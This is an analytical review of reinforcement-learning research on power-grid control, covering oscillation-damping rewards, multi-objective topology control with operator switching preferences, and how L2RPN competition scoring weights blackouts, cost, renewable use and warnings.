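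This result is weaker evidence about the added goal than the rest of the experiment, because it compares clearing times with those under business as usual, not with those of the thermal-only agents. Business as usual was chosen as the baseline because its damping was lower. But it also leaves generator output unchanged and lets the slack generator exceed its limits, and a generator's output before a fault strongly affects how quickly it loses step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from redispatch, which the thermal-only agents also used. Voltage settings also affect clearing times directly, so the longer times are not necessarily due to damping.

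### What the weights permit

This reward enforces thermal limits through penalties, so an agent can in principle accept overloads in return for more damping. In the best episode, the difference in damping was 7.59 percentage points, which adds 20 × 0.0759 = 1.52 points per step. Three predicted N-1 overloads subtract 1.50. If an agent could get that much damping only by accepting three such overloads, it would score very slightly higher by doing so, and clearly higher if it had to accept only one or two.

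The penalty for an actual overload is 25 points, which is much harder to offset. No improvement from a stable state could offset it within a single step, because even a damping ratio of 100 per cent earns only 20 points. But if the overload lasted only one step and the better damping continued, the gain of 1.52 points per step would offset the penalty after 17 of the episode's 20 steps. It would take 18 steps with the discount of 1 per cent per step that training applies to later rewards.

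A real grid keeps running after 20 steps. If the gain continued indefinitely, its discounted value would approach 1.52 / (1 − 0.99), or 152 points. A penalty of 31 points would rule out the exchange within a 20-step episode, but continuous operation would require a penalty of more than 152.

Even without the damping goal, an agent can make some trades of this sort. Redispatching 50 megawatts incurs a penalty of 1 point, the same as two N-1 overloads lasting one step, so the agent may do better by tolerating a brief loss of N-1 security. The penalties also ignore how large an overload is. A line at 101 per cent of its limit incurs the same penalty as one at 150 per cent, and a line at 99 per cent incurs none. An agent could therefore give up almost all of its thermal margin for a little damping without any penalty, and the published violation counts would not show it.

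The tests produced so few overloads that the agents cannot have been routinely sacrificing thermal security for damping. They likely seldom had to choose between the two on this grid, since they could improve damping through voltage settings and relieve the lines through redispatch. The two goals might conflict more often in a more heavily loaded grid. The experiment also compares only two damping weights, zero and 20, and the weights were tuned by hand to produce agents that respected the thermal limits. It shows that one combination of weights works, but not how far the damping weight could be raised before violations became common.

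### Damping as a limit

Grid companies usually set a minimum for damping rather than maximising it. Western Power's *Power System Stability Requirements Guideline* (2021) requires a damping ratio of at least 10 per cent on Western Australia's main grid. NESO, Britain's system operator, expects the same minimum for all oscillation modes in the eigenvalue studies covered by its *Guidance on Oscillation Assessment for Inverter Based Resources (IBRs)* (2025), which concerns plants that connect through converters. A technical group at ENTSO-E uses 5 per cent for converters that help to form the grid's voltage. Giraud, Vorwerk and colleagues likewise count an operating point as secure only if it is feasible and meets a minimum level of damping.

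The reward in the Danish experiment has no such threshold, so a rise from 14 to 15 per cent earns as much as a rise from 4 to 5. If the designers had stopped rewarding damping above 10 per cent, going from 7.78 per cent to the threshold would earn 0.44 points per step, less than the penalty for a single N-1 overload. Offsetting an N-0 overload would take 57 steps, almost three times the length of an episode. A cap would remove both exchanges in the best episode while still rewarding the agent for reaching the British and Australian standard. But an agent starting at 4 per cent damping could still earn 1.2 points per step by reaching 10, enough to outweigh two N-1 overloads.

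The damping ratio alone also doesn't determine how quickly an oscillation dies out. Western Power also requires every oscillation to halve within 5 seconds. At a damping ratio of 10 per cent, a slow swing at 0.2 hertz, like one of those in Iberia, takes about 5.5 seconds to halve, so it would meet the damping-ratio requirement but fail the halving-time requirement. An agent rewarded only for the ratio has no incentive to make the swing halve faster.

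### The missing voltage margin

Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the Iberian blackout as evidence that damping measures can do harm if operators ignore the state of the grid. Yet their reward has no term for the distance between the voltage and its limits. It penalizes changing a voltage setting but not leaving it at 1.05, the top of the permitted range. If that setting gave slightly better damping than 1.00, an agent could move there in one action, lose 1 point and receive the extra damping reward for the rest of the episode. The paper reports how often the agents changed voltage settings, but not where the settings ended up, so it is unclear how much voltage margin the agents gave up for better damping.

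The hard range gives some protection, but it limits only the settings of the two generators that the agent controls. Voltage elsewhere in the grid also depends on the loads and on the flows through the lines. The N-1 check tests for overloaded lines and transformers after an outage, but not for high voltage. The paper also does not describe any relays that disconnect generators when the voltage rises, and without them the simulation cannot reproduce a cascade like the one in Spain.

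Adding a voltage penalty might not fix this. The frequency controller in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) has one, with a weight of 10, compared with 1 for frequency deviations and 0.1 for operating cost. The penalty grows with the size of a violation, which is better than counting violations. But it is zero everywhere inside the permitted voltage band, so a voltage at the edge scores as well as one in the middle. The penalty is used only to guide training, and separate safety checks enforce the limits in operation.

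A voltage problem is easier to notice when researchers report it separately from the total score. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a collection of simulated power-system tasks, does this for a local distribution network. Without control, the network had about 0.21 voltage violations per step. An agent trained with PPO, the learning algorithm the Danish team also used, cut energy losses by 34 per cent and violations to 0.0003 per step, so the two aims were largely compatible in that network. Another algorithm, SAC, had lower losses in every paired episode than a version of PPO designed to respect constraints, but it also had the highest violation rate of the four learned methods.

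The Danish result has other limits. All three generators in the model grid are conventional machines, whereas the first Iberian oscillation came from a renewable plant's converter. The loads behave like simple resistors and coils, so their consumption rises with the square of the voltage. A 5 per cent rise in voltage therefore increases consumption by about 10 per cent. Many real loads respond less strongly, and how loads respond to voltage can change both the damping and how a voltage setting affects the damping. The 500 test trajectories were new to the agents, but they came from the same random process as the training data, and every episode began in the same state. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept and leaves larger grids for later.

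### Frequency control with a voltage goal

Voltage can also be the added goal. In *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control*, Lai, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained an agent to stabilise a grid whose frequency is falling after a fault. They used the PPO algorithm and a 39-bus test grid. The reward penalises frequency violations, lasting voltage deviations and the cost of control. The agent can only redispatch generators and disconnect consumers in stages, so it has to influence voltage indirectly, by changing the flow of active power (the kind that does useful work).

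In the Iberian blackout, automatic load shedding pushed the voltage higher. An agent penalized for voltage deviations has an incentive to account for that side effect before disconnecting customers. In simulation, the 60-hertz grid stayed above 59.58 hertz and returned to 59.91 hertz within 40 seconds. The agent also handled fault locations it had not been trained on, loads between 90 and 110 per cent of the usual level, and communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds.

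Voltage deviation after the fault stayed within 0.067 per unit. If this is the deviation from nominal voltage, the worst case lies outside the 0.95 to 1.05 band that the Danish agents' settings had to stay within. Lai and colleagues report that their agent stabilised the grid with much less load shedding than an existing learned controller. However, the two controllers were designed separately and may differ in more than one goal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding voltage to the reward.

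## Adding operators' switching preferences to grid topology control

The goals added to a controller can describe how operators like to run a grid, as well as physical properties such as damping. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) adds two operator preferences to a topology controller, staying near the grid's default layout and switching rarely. The research was a master's thesis project by authors at the German grid operator 50Hertz, the Dutch operator TenneT and Delft University of Technology. In simulation, controllers with these goals kept the grid running longer than controllers trained on line loading alone, especially when lines failed. But the comparison gave the controllers with the added goals an advantage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the goals themselves.

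### Why operators want few changes

A large substation typically has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. A switch called a coupler joins the two busbars. In the default layout every coupler is closed, so each substation acts as a single node and power has many paths through the grid. Opening a coupler splits the substation into two nodes, which can steer power away from an overloaded line but leaves fewer paths.

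The default layout also helps operators avoid problems that line loading doesn't reveal. Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, name three relevant constraints: limits on the voltage difference between separated busbars, limits on short-circuit currents, and procedures for restoring the grid after a blackout. Operators mostly respect these constraints by keeping to a layout that has long worked. If they leave it, they have to check every constraint again.

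Each switching action causes mechanical wear and carries a small risk of equipment failure or human error, according to Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*.

Operators' preferences for switching rarely and for staying close to the default layout can conflict. A grid that changes layout at midnight and stays there has switched only once but spends the whole day away from the default. Lautenbacher and colleagues found that policies that switched less tended to deviate more from the default.

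### The three rewards

The controller receives three separate rewards at every five-minute step. The line loading reward, which the authors took from RTE's grid-control competitions, is

R = Σ (limit − current)²,

summed over all lines, with an overloaded line contributing zero.

For the default-layout goal, the software counts the substations in which at least one element is on a different busbar from usual. The controller receives a positive reward if the count is zero, a small penalty if it is above zero but within a threshold, and a larger penalty beyond that. The switching reward has the same stepped form but is based on the number of switching actions so far in the current interval, such as an hour or a day. The paper does not give the thresholds or the sizes of the rewards and penalties.

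Two of these formulas create incentives the designers probably did not intend. Squaring the spare capacity favours uneven loading. Two identical lines that are each half empty score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a line that is 90 per cent empty beside one that is 10 per cent empty scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A line at 150 per cent of its limit also scores the same as one at 100 per cent. If the software uses the printed formula, the single-goal controller was rewarded for filling one line to empty another, and almost any added goal that discouraged rerouting might have helped it.

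The switching count accumulates until the interval ends. With one-day intervals of 288 steps, a switch in the first step incurs a penalty 288 times, but a switch in the last step incurs it only once. The controller therefore has an incentive to put off a needed action until just before the count resets.

### One policy for each set of weights

The training algorithm is a version of PPO. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward from the present state. If an action turns out better than predicted, it has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. Here the critic makes three predictions, one per goal, so each action has three advantages. The algorithm combines them in a weighted sum:

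A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose splitting a substation relieves a line and has advantages of +2 for loading, −1 for deviation and −3 for switching. With respective weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.6 = +0.4, so training reinforces the action. Changing the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 makes the sum 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.4, so training discourages it.

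### Choosing the next weights to train

Deep optimistic linear support (DOL) is an outer loop around this training that chooses which weights to try next and collects the resulting policies in a set. For example, suppose the two goals are again savings and spare capacity, and policy A scores (10, 0), policy B scores (0, 10) and a compromise C scores (6, 6). Let *a* be the weight on savings.

1. DOL first trains at the extreme weights, a = 1 and a = 0, and finds A and B.
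2. It then looks for the corner weight, where the best policy in the set changes. For A and B this is a = 0.5, where both score 5.
3. It calculates the most that a new policy could gain there. Nothing found so far rules out a policy scoring (10, 10), so the possible gain is 5. DOL trains at a = 0.5 and finds C, which scores 6.
4. The new corners are at a = 0.4 and a = 0.6. If C is the best policy at a = 0.5, no policy's two scores can add up to more than 12. At a = 0.6 the best conceivable policy is therefore (10, 2), which scores 6.8 against 6 for A and C. The possible gain has shrunk to 0.8.

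The loop next trains at the corner with the largest possible gain. It stops when no corners remain or, in this study, after a fixed number of training runs. The procedure is the same with three goals, except that the weights form a triangle instead of a line.

DOL relies on weighted sums, so it misses compromises like the earlier (4, 4). It returns the best policy for every possible weighting, which may be fewer policies than an operator would want to see.

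The calculation in step 4 also assumes that each training run finds the best policy for its weights. That is doubtful here, because the full training budget was 2,048 samples, about the number of steps in one simulated week, compared with 500,000 for the agents in the Danish damping study. After so little training, a policy may score badly because it has not learned enough, and DOL may then rule out weights that would have produced a good policy with more training.

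Lautenbacher and colleagues compared DOL with choosing weights at random. DOL's policies were closer to the reference front, at an average distance of 0.84 versus 2.22, although the researchers built that front by pooling the results of both methods. DOL also had a higher average hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies covers, but the difference between 44.6 and 37.4 is small given standard deviations of about 27 for DOL and 32 for random weights.

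### How long the grid survived

All experiments used a five-bus grid in Grid2Op, with 16 week-long scenarios for training, two for validation and two for testing. The researchers repeated them with up to 20 random seeds. To simulate outages, a separate program disconnected lines at random, up to twice a day in one setting and up to four times a day in another.

For each seed, they selected from the multi-goal set the policy that kept the grid running longest, leaving out policies trained at the extreme weights. They compared it with a policy trained on line loading alone. The table gives the average share of the week that each survived:

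| Outages | Three goals | Line loading only | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83% | 82.66% | 12.17 |
| Up to two a day | 97.68% | 58.61% | 39.07 |
| Up to four a day | 90.33% | 66.47% | 23.86 |

With up to two outages a day, the multi-goal policies lasted 6.8 days on average and the single-goal policies 4.1. (The paper prints the first difference as 10.17, apparently a slip in subtraction.)

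Lautenbacher and colleagues conclude that learning to deviate and switch less leads to more robust strategies. On this view, the added goals make the controller prefer states that can withstand the loss of a line. This is plausible because a grid with more paths can spread a lost line's power more widely, and it would also explain why the advantage is larger with outages than without.

### The best of several attempts

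The selection step could produce much of this advantage even if the added goals did nothing. Suppose that every trained policy has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the whole week and otherwise fails after 60 per cent of it. A single policy then survives 80 per cent of the week on average. The best of five survives the whole week unless all five fail early, which happens once in 32 cases, so its average is 98.75 per cent. Comparing the two would show a gain of almost 19 percentage points even though the methods are identical.

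How serious the problem is depends on which scenarios the researchers used to select the policy, and the paper does not specify them. If they used the test scenarios, the multi-goal scores are too high, because the selection would favor a policy that was merely lucky in those two weeks. If they used the validation scenarios, the scores are unbiased, but the multi-goal approach still had several attempts while the single-goal approach had one. The gain might then come from having more candidates rather than more goals.

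The same objection applies to the study's claim about efficient training. With half the training budget, the multi-goal policies survived 95.27 per cent of the week, compared with 73.39 per cent for the single-goal policies. But that budget is per policy, so training five policies at half the budget takes two and a half times as much training as one policy at the full budget.

The results also look noisy. More frequent outages should shorten survival, yet the single-goal average rises by almost 8 points between the moderate and the frequent setting, and the multi-goal average rises by almost 3 points between no outages and moderate ones. Training with outages might make agents more robust, but that would not explain why the multi-goal average falls by 7 points when outages become frequent. Multi-goal policies also do slightly better on half the training budget than on the full one. The paper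 reports no spread for any of these averages. Using twenty seeds reduces the noise from training, but every seed is tested on the same two weeks, so one difficult evening could dominate the results.

Noise of this size probably does not explain gaps of 24 and 39 points by itself, but it might when combined with selection, because picking the best of several results helps more when they vary more. The single-goal results may well vary more under outages, which would widen the gap in the same settings where the robustness explanation predicts a wider one.

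Alternatively, the added goals may have helped mainly because the agents had trained so little. Such an agent probably switches almost at random, and penalties for switching and deviation quickly teach it to leave the grid unchanged. Lautenbacher and colleagues similarly credit the added goals with producing effective strategies early in training. If so, the advantage could disappear with longer training, and a policy that never acts might do just as well on this small grid.

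### A fair comparison

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the single-goal and multi-goal methods the same number of attempts. For each seed, they could train as many single-goal policies as there are policies in the multi-goal set, pick the best of each group on the validation weeks, and score both on test weeks not used in the choice. They would need many more than two test weeks, drawn from different seasons. They should test both policies on the same outages and report the spread of the differences alongside the average. Including a do-nothing policy would show how much skill the task requires.

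Testing the robustness explanation would require further runs that add each goal on its own and record how heavily an outage would load the lines at each step. If the explanation is right, the policies that survive longer should have more N-1 margin before an outage. The policies that DOL produced may already provide some evidence, since each has a known weight on the default layout. Survival should rise with that weight, at least up to a point.

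### Evidence from larger grids

Data from the Dutch grid suggest that the two added goals affect security differently. Groeneveld and colleagues studied one heavily congested day on part of TenneT's network and calculated every Pareto-optimal 24-hour plan within fixed limits on switching and the number of open couplers. They compared the plans on four objectives: the worst N-1 line loading, the number of switches, the number of open couplers and the hours spent away from the default layout. In the default layout, the worst N-1 loading reached 144 per cent. Some plans had no predicted N-1 overload, but all of them kept the grid out of the default layout for the whole day.

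Infrequent switching was much easier to reconcile with security, since a plan with a single switch could bring the loading below 100 per cent, and one with five switches brought it down to about 80 per cent. On that day, a controller that put enough weight on the default layout would have given up N-1 security to stay there. The preference for the default may therefore make a grid more robust when lines are lightly loaded and less robust when they are congested. These calculations cover only thermal overloads in a simplified power-flow model, so they leave out some of the reasons operators value the default layout.

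The default layout is also not automatically safe against faults inside a substation. In *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies*, Rajaei and Cremer (2026) criticise existing methods for neglecting the security of substation layouts, particularly in substations with no split. Both also co-authored the 2025 study.

El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* that existing multi-objective reinforcement learning cannot handle the number of states and actions in a real grid. For a TenneT grid with 1,659 substations, they trained a single agent with fixed weights to propose a layout for each hour. A separate planner then varied the limit on the number of switches and searched for the best day-ahead plan under each limit, so the operator can see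 what each additional switch would achieve.

The test covered far more than two weeks of data. The method found a plan with N-1 loading below 100 per cent for all 31 test days from the same period as the training data, and for more than three quarters of 181 later days. This evaluation also counted the best plan for each day, but that is fairer than selecting a policy by its survival, because the planner can calculate each plan's loading before the day begins. This advantage depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

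The EU-funded project AI4REALNET, which supported the 2025 study, has also published code for a larger competition grid. The code, *MORL Extension of PPO for L2RPN (Grid2Op)*, has a gated mode in which secondary goals, including one called simplicity, add to the score only after survival passes a threshold. This prevents an agent from earning reward for a simple layout while the grid keeps failing early, but it protects only that minimum level of survival. The code includes do-nothing and random baselines, which are useful for a fairer comparison, but its documentation reports no results.

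### Who chooses, and from what

The 2025 study offers operators a set of policies but recommends the one that survived longest, on the grounds that an operator's ultimate goal is to keep the system secure for as long as possible. That rule does not account for how often the policy switches or how far it strays from the default layout. If two policies survive equally long, an operator would presumably want the one that switches less, but the rule selects whichever comes first in the list.

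TenneT's planning tool, described in *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024), leaves the decision to operators. It shows them the worst N-0 and N-1 loading for every hour of each plan, along with the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. They can then inspect individual outages and switch positions. They choose the default layout if it is feasible. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest a similar order, in which operators first discard plans with predicted overloads and then choose among the rest by preference. Under this order, security is a limit, and the switching goals are used only to choose between plans that meet it.

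This order works only if the set contains secure plans. Groeneveld and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, a common way to approximate a Pareto front, on the same Dutch day. The best version of this search found 9 of the 83 distinct trade-offs and no plan below 100 per cent. An operator given only those results would have concluded that switching could not make the grid secure.

Selection can also mislead operators when the predictions are rough. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a planning tool that two European operators are evaluating. It screens hundreds of thousands of layouts with a simplified power-flow model and checks the most promising with a full one. On one of the two grids, only 16.9 per cent of the candidates passed the full check. About a quarter failed because the simplified model had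 predicted an improvement but the full check found that overloads had not shrunk or more lines were critical. Searching for the best predicted result tends to find layouts whose benefits the simplified model overestimates, much as picking the longest-lived policy tends to find a lucky one.

A small predicted advantage is therefore a poor reason to accept a more complicated plan. On the same grid, the best plan reduced the total N-1 overload from 2,637 to 905 megawatts by splitting two substations and disconnecting two lines. Another plan reduced it to 918 megawatts by disconnecting two lines without splitting any substations. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler plan, because the 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds a typical forecast error.

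Operators also have knowledge that the optimiser lacks. Gardner and colleagues list 14 constraints on switching, and the optimisation software used in Germany can directly include only four of them. The rest include short-circuit currents, system stability and the availability of staff. *InnOpTEM*, the final report of a German research project (Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that operators still have to check extensively for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power shifting into lower-voltage grids.

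These checks take time, so operators have less time for each option when the list is long. German operators have about 45 minutes for the manual topology stage of day-ahead planning, according to Westerbeck and colleagues. Viebahn and colleagues found that giving operators a new set of unfamiliar plans every day could overload them, so the first version of TenneT's tool used a fixed shortlist, which staff would review about once a month.

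Choosing a learned policy is harder than choosing a plan because operators can check tomorrow's plan hour by hour, while a policy will also act in situations nobody has simulated. Before approving a policy, operators would need to know how it performed in weeks not used to select it, including its worst N-1 loading, its switch count and the circumstances of each failure, details that a single survival percentage leaves out.

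Operators may also find a better compromise than any on the list. In a case study on a 120-bus test grid, Gardner and colleagues started from an optimised 12-hour schedule with 76 switching actions. They edited the schedule and reran the optimiser, reducing the switching actions to 10 and worsening the objective, mainly the cost of relieving congestion, by only 0.2 per cent. The original optimiser could not have proposed the final schedule, because the schedule included a layout that was not among the optimiser's options.

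## Scoring grid controllers on blackouts, cost and carbon

Control room operators can compare plans on several measures at once, but a competition needs a single ranking, so its organisers decide in advance how much a blackout counts against a euro of fuel or an hour of unused wind power. This weighting has changed in almost every edition of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a competition series that RTE launched in 2019. Each team submits an agent, and the organisers run it in the Grid2Op simulator on weeks of grid data that the team has not seen.

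### From spare capacity to cost and carbon

The 2019 edition scored safety margin directly, by adding up the spare capacity of all lines at every five-minute step (*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, 2019). Agents could change only the topology. The organisers expected that increasing this one measure would also reduce losses and slow the ageing of equipment.

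*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition of the competition, which switched to scoring agents on operating cost. Agents had to supply every consumer for a simulated week, or 2,016 steps, as cheaply as possible. The week ended early, with a "game over", as soon as any consumer lost supply. To test robustness, one track added an opponent, a program that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. Marot and colleagues report that agents became more robust by training against it, but the best agent in that track still scored 59.26 out of a possible 100.

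Van der Sar and colleagues explain that agents in the 2021 edition earned points for raising an alarm in good time before a game over, and more points for naming the correct area out of three. A limited attention budget kept them from raising alarms constantly.

Carbon was first considered in 2022, but only in the design of the grid that the agents had to run. For *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) generated scenarios in which fossil fuels supplied less than 3 per cent of the electricity, on a grid with 186 lines, 62 generators and 7 batteries. The score still counted only monetary costs, so an agent gained nothing by avoiding emissions as such. In 2023, the use of renewable energy became a separately weighted part of the score.

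| Edition | What the score counted |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Spare capacity on the lines |
| 2020 | Operating cost, including blackouts |
| 2021 | Operation, plus alarms before a failure |
| 2022 | Operating cost, including blackouts, on a nearly carbon-free grid |
| 2023 | Operating cost (0.60), warnings (0.25), renewable use (0.15) |
| 2026 | Operating cost (0.80), renewable use (0.20) |

### Blackouts at the market price

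Serré and colleagues divide the 2022 cost into three parts. Energy lost as heat in the lines costs its market price. The agent's own actions, such as redispatch and the use of batteries, also cost money. If the grid fails before the week is over, the agent incurs a further cost:

blackout cost = energy still to be supplied that week × current market price.

Suppose consumers draw 3,000 megawatts on average, electricity costs €50 per megawatt-hour, and the lines lose 60 megawatts. A full week of losses then costs about €0.5 million. A blackout in the first minutes of the week costs about €25 million, fifty times as much, and a blackout halfway through costs half of that. An agent that minimises total cost will usually avoid blackouts, but only because they are expensive, since reliability is priced into the objective and not enforced by a constraint.

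The scoring formula does not guarantee that an agent that completes the week will score better than one that fails late in it. Serré and colleagues write that completing the week always scores better because the blackout cost is so much higher than the others. But in the example, a blackout one hour before the end of the week costs €150,000, so an agent that had saved more than that on redispatch would have a lower total cost than one that supplied everyone throughout.

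The price also depends more on when an outage happens than on how much damage it does. Because the loss of any consumer ends the week's run, an outage at one substation on Monday morning costs as much as a blackout of the whole grid from then until Sunday night. The same outage late on Sunday evening costs almost nothing. The market price also underestimates the harm, since people in a blackout usually lose far more than the value of the electricity they would have used.

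The organisers convert each week's cost into a score between −100 and 100. An immediate blackout scores −100, and an agent that does nothing scores 0. Completing the week earns 80 points, and reducing costs further earns up to 20 more. Most agents have been too unreliable for those last 20 points to matter much. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) applied the 2022 score to several learned and rule-based controllers. The best averaged 41.81 and had a median survival time of 1,263 steps, well short of a week.

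As agents improve, averaging over weeks becomes a greater problem. Suppose one agent completes all ten weeks and scores 80 in each. Another runs the grid more cheaply and scores 95 in nine weeks, but in the tenth it fails as early as an agent that does nothing and scores 0. Its average is 85.5, so it ranks higher despite the blackout. Even if completing a week always scored higher than failing it, the average could favour the agent that fails. If reliability were a constraint, the organisers would compare the number of completed weeks first and use cost only to break ties.

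### Renewable use as a measure of carbon

In 2023 the organisers wanted agents to limit the emissions caused by their interventions. The grid had 30 per cent renewable generation, to represent France in 2035. Artelys, whose agent finished first on the leaderboard, explains in its white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that the renewable score rises as the agent curtails less wind and solar power.

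Curtailment is only a rough measure of emissions. If an agent relieves a line by raising a gas plant's output by 50 megawatts and lowering a nuclear plant's by the same amount, emissions rise, but the renewable score stays the same because no wind or solar power goes unused. The operating cost does not reflect the difference either. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore* prices every megawatt-hour of losses, redispatch, curtailment or battery use at the rate of the most expensive generator running at the time.

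Curtailment counts against an agent twice, as an operating cost and as unused renewable energy. Yet reducing wind output near an overloaded line can be one of the quickest ways to protect it. An agent trained on this score has a stronger incentive to delay curtailment than one trained on cost alone, so it may accept more risk of an overload. It is unclear how often this happened in 2023, because the published scores do not link individual blackouts to curtailment decisions.

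The third part of the 2023 score covered alerts, which an agent had to raise when it expected that it could not cope with losing a line in the next hour. According to Artelys, a perfect agent would never need to raise an alert, while a poor one should do so often. The white paper treats such agents as assistants to human operators, who need time to step in.

### The 2023 ranking under other weights

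RTE (2023) set the weights in its scoring code at 0.60 for operation, 0.15 for renewable use and 0.25 for warnings. They reproduce the totals in the white paper. For Artelys, for example,

0.60 × 61.52 + 0.15 × 85.1 + 0.25 × 61.13 = 64.96.

The last column of the table shows what the totals would be without warnings, with operation and renewable use still weighted 4 to 1.

| Agent | Operation | Renewable use | Warnings | Official total | Total without warnings |
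|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 | 66.24 |
| Runner-up | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 | 69.16 |
| Third | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 | 65.58 |

The runner-up was slightly better at operation and much better at using renewable energy. Artelys came first because of its warnings. To find where the order changes, let w be the weight on warnings and keep the other two parts at 4 to 1. The runner-up leads by 2.93 points on those two parts together, and Artelys leads by 12.16 on warnings, so they tie when

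2.93 × (1 − w) = 12.16 × w, which gives w ≈ 0.19.

The official weight of 0.25 on warnings is above that point, and Artelys won by 0.85 points. With a weight of 0.15, the runner-up would have won by 0.66 points. The ranking also depends on the weight given to renewable energy. If the weight on warnings stays at 0.25, moving about 0.07 of weight from operation to renewable use is enough to put the runner-up ahead.

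Neither Artelys's agent nor the runner-up dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto front of the three entries, while the runner-up dominates the third-placed agent. Only the weights put Artelys ahead of the runner-up. The alternative 4-to-1 rule without warnings has a basis in RTE's own scoring. RTE's second track that year, which tested how well agents adapted to a more realistic simulator, left warnings out of the score, and the 4-to-1 rule produces exactly the 66.24 that Artelys gives as its baseline for that track.

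Either weighting is defensible, depending on who would be in control. If a human operator supervises the agent, a timely warning can help that person prevent a blackout that the agent cannot, so better warnings are worth some loss of efficiency. If nobody is there to respond, warnings don't prevent blackouts. A single leaderboard applies one weighting for every user, even though a grid operator could read the three separate scores and choose its own.

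RTE's code also lets the warning score lower an agent's total far more than the renewable score can. The warning score can fall to −300, while the renewable score cannot go below −100. With a weight of 0.25, a warning score of −300 subtracts 75 points, which would cancel perfect scores of 100 in both of the other parts (60 + 15 = 75). Such a steep penalty makes sense if operators would stop trusting an agent that misjudges its own limits, but it also means that the nominal weights understate how much warnings can affect the result.

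None of the scores in the table is a count of blackouts. Artelys published no number of completed weeks for either of the two leading agents, and their operation scores combine survival with cost. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, a blog post on later versions of another team's agent, gives both kinds of figure. The versions differ in how the agent coordinates its actions across the grid's three zones:

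| Coordination | Weeks completed (of 208) | Operation | Renewable use | Warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones act independently | 135 | 58.93 | 90.14 | 35.07 | 57.65 |
| Zones act in order of priority | 150 | 61.50 | 88.56 | 44.61 | 61.33 |
| One agent for the whole grid | 149 | 61.29 | 88.65 | 42.94 | 60.80 |

The version that acts in order of priority completed 15 more weeks than the version with independent zones, but its operation score was only 2.57 points higher, which adds 1.5 points to the total. A warning score six points higher would have added as much. This comparison is approximate, because the operation score also reflects costs and gives partial credit for weeks that fail late. But it suggests that the 12-point lead in warnings that put Artelys first added about twice as much to the total as avoiding 15 blackouts in 208 weeks.

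The independent version also used the most renewable energy and completed the fewest weeks. This is consistent with the two goals conflicting, but poor coordination between zones could have caused the extra blackouts by itself.

### More completed weeks and a lower score

AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* describes three contests that the EU-funded project planned for 2026, on power grids, railways and air traffic. The power-grid contest continued the L2RPN series with a grid derived from the 2023 edition. It dropped warnings from the score and gave operation a weight of 0.8 and low carbon a weight of 0.2. Low carbon was again measured by the share of available renewable energy used. Under those weights, the 2023 runner-up would have beaten Artelys by almost three points.

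*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The controller has no learned policy. When the grid is under stress, it lists possible actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each and picks the one with the lowest cost. It makes 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds each.

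The controller's cost function differs from the competition's score. It assigns an infinite penalty to any action whose simulation ends in a game over, so no saving can justify that action. This makes reliability a constraint again for the ten minutes that the simulation covers. The penalty for overloads is finite but very large. An overload of about 1.6 per cent on a single line is penalised as heavily as curtailing all wind and solar output. A team can therefore design its controller to give security almost complete priority, even though the competition's score puts a price on blackouts.

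The controller completed 184 of 208 weeks in the validation phase and scored 72.93. In the final test, which used a different set of 208 weeks, it completed 189 but scored 64.39. Krame Kadurha and colleagues have not isolated the cause of the lower score.

If five failed weeks worth 0 points had become completed weeks worth 80, the total score would have risen by about 1.5 points, but it fell by 8.5. Renewable use could explain the whole fall only if that part of the score had dropped by 43 points, so the operation score probably fell too. This may be because the organisers scale each week's score by how well doing nothing works that week, so the same performance earns fewer points when the grid survives longer without intervention. The 19 failures in the final test may also have come earlier in the week than the 24 in validation.

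The validation score may have been too high to begin with, because the team used 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the validation weeks to decide which features to keep. This favours features that happen to suit those weeks. Choosing the longest-lived of several policies creates a similar bias.

A grid operator who cared most about completed weeks would consider the final test the better result, although its official score is clearly lower. Neither result is close to what a real grid needs. Nineteen failures in 208 weeks is about one every 11 weeks, and even a perfect record over those four years would be weak evidence about blackouts as rare as the one in Iberia.

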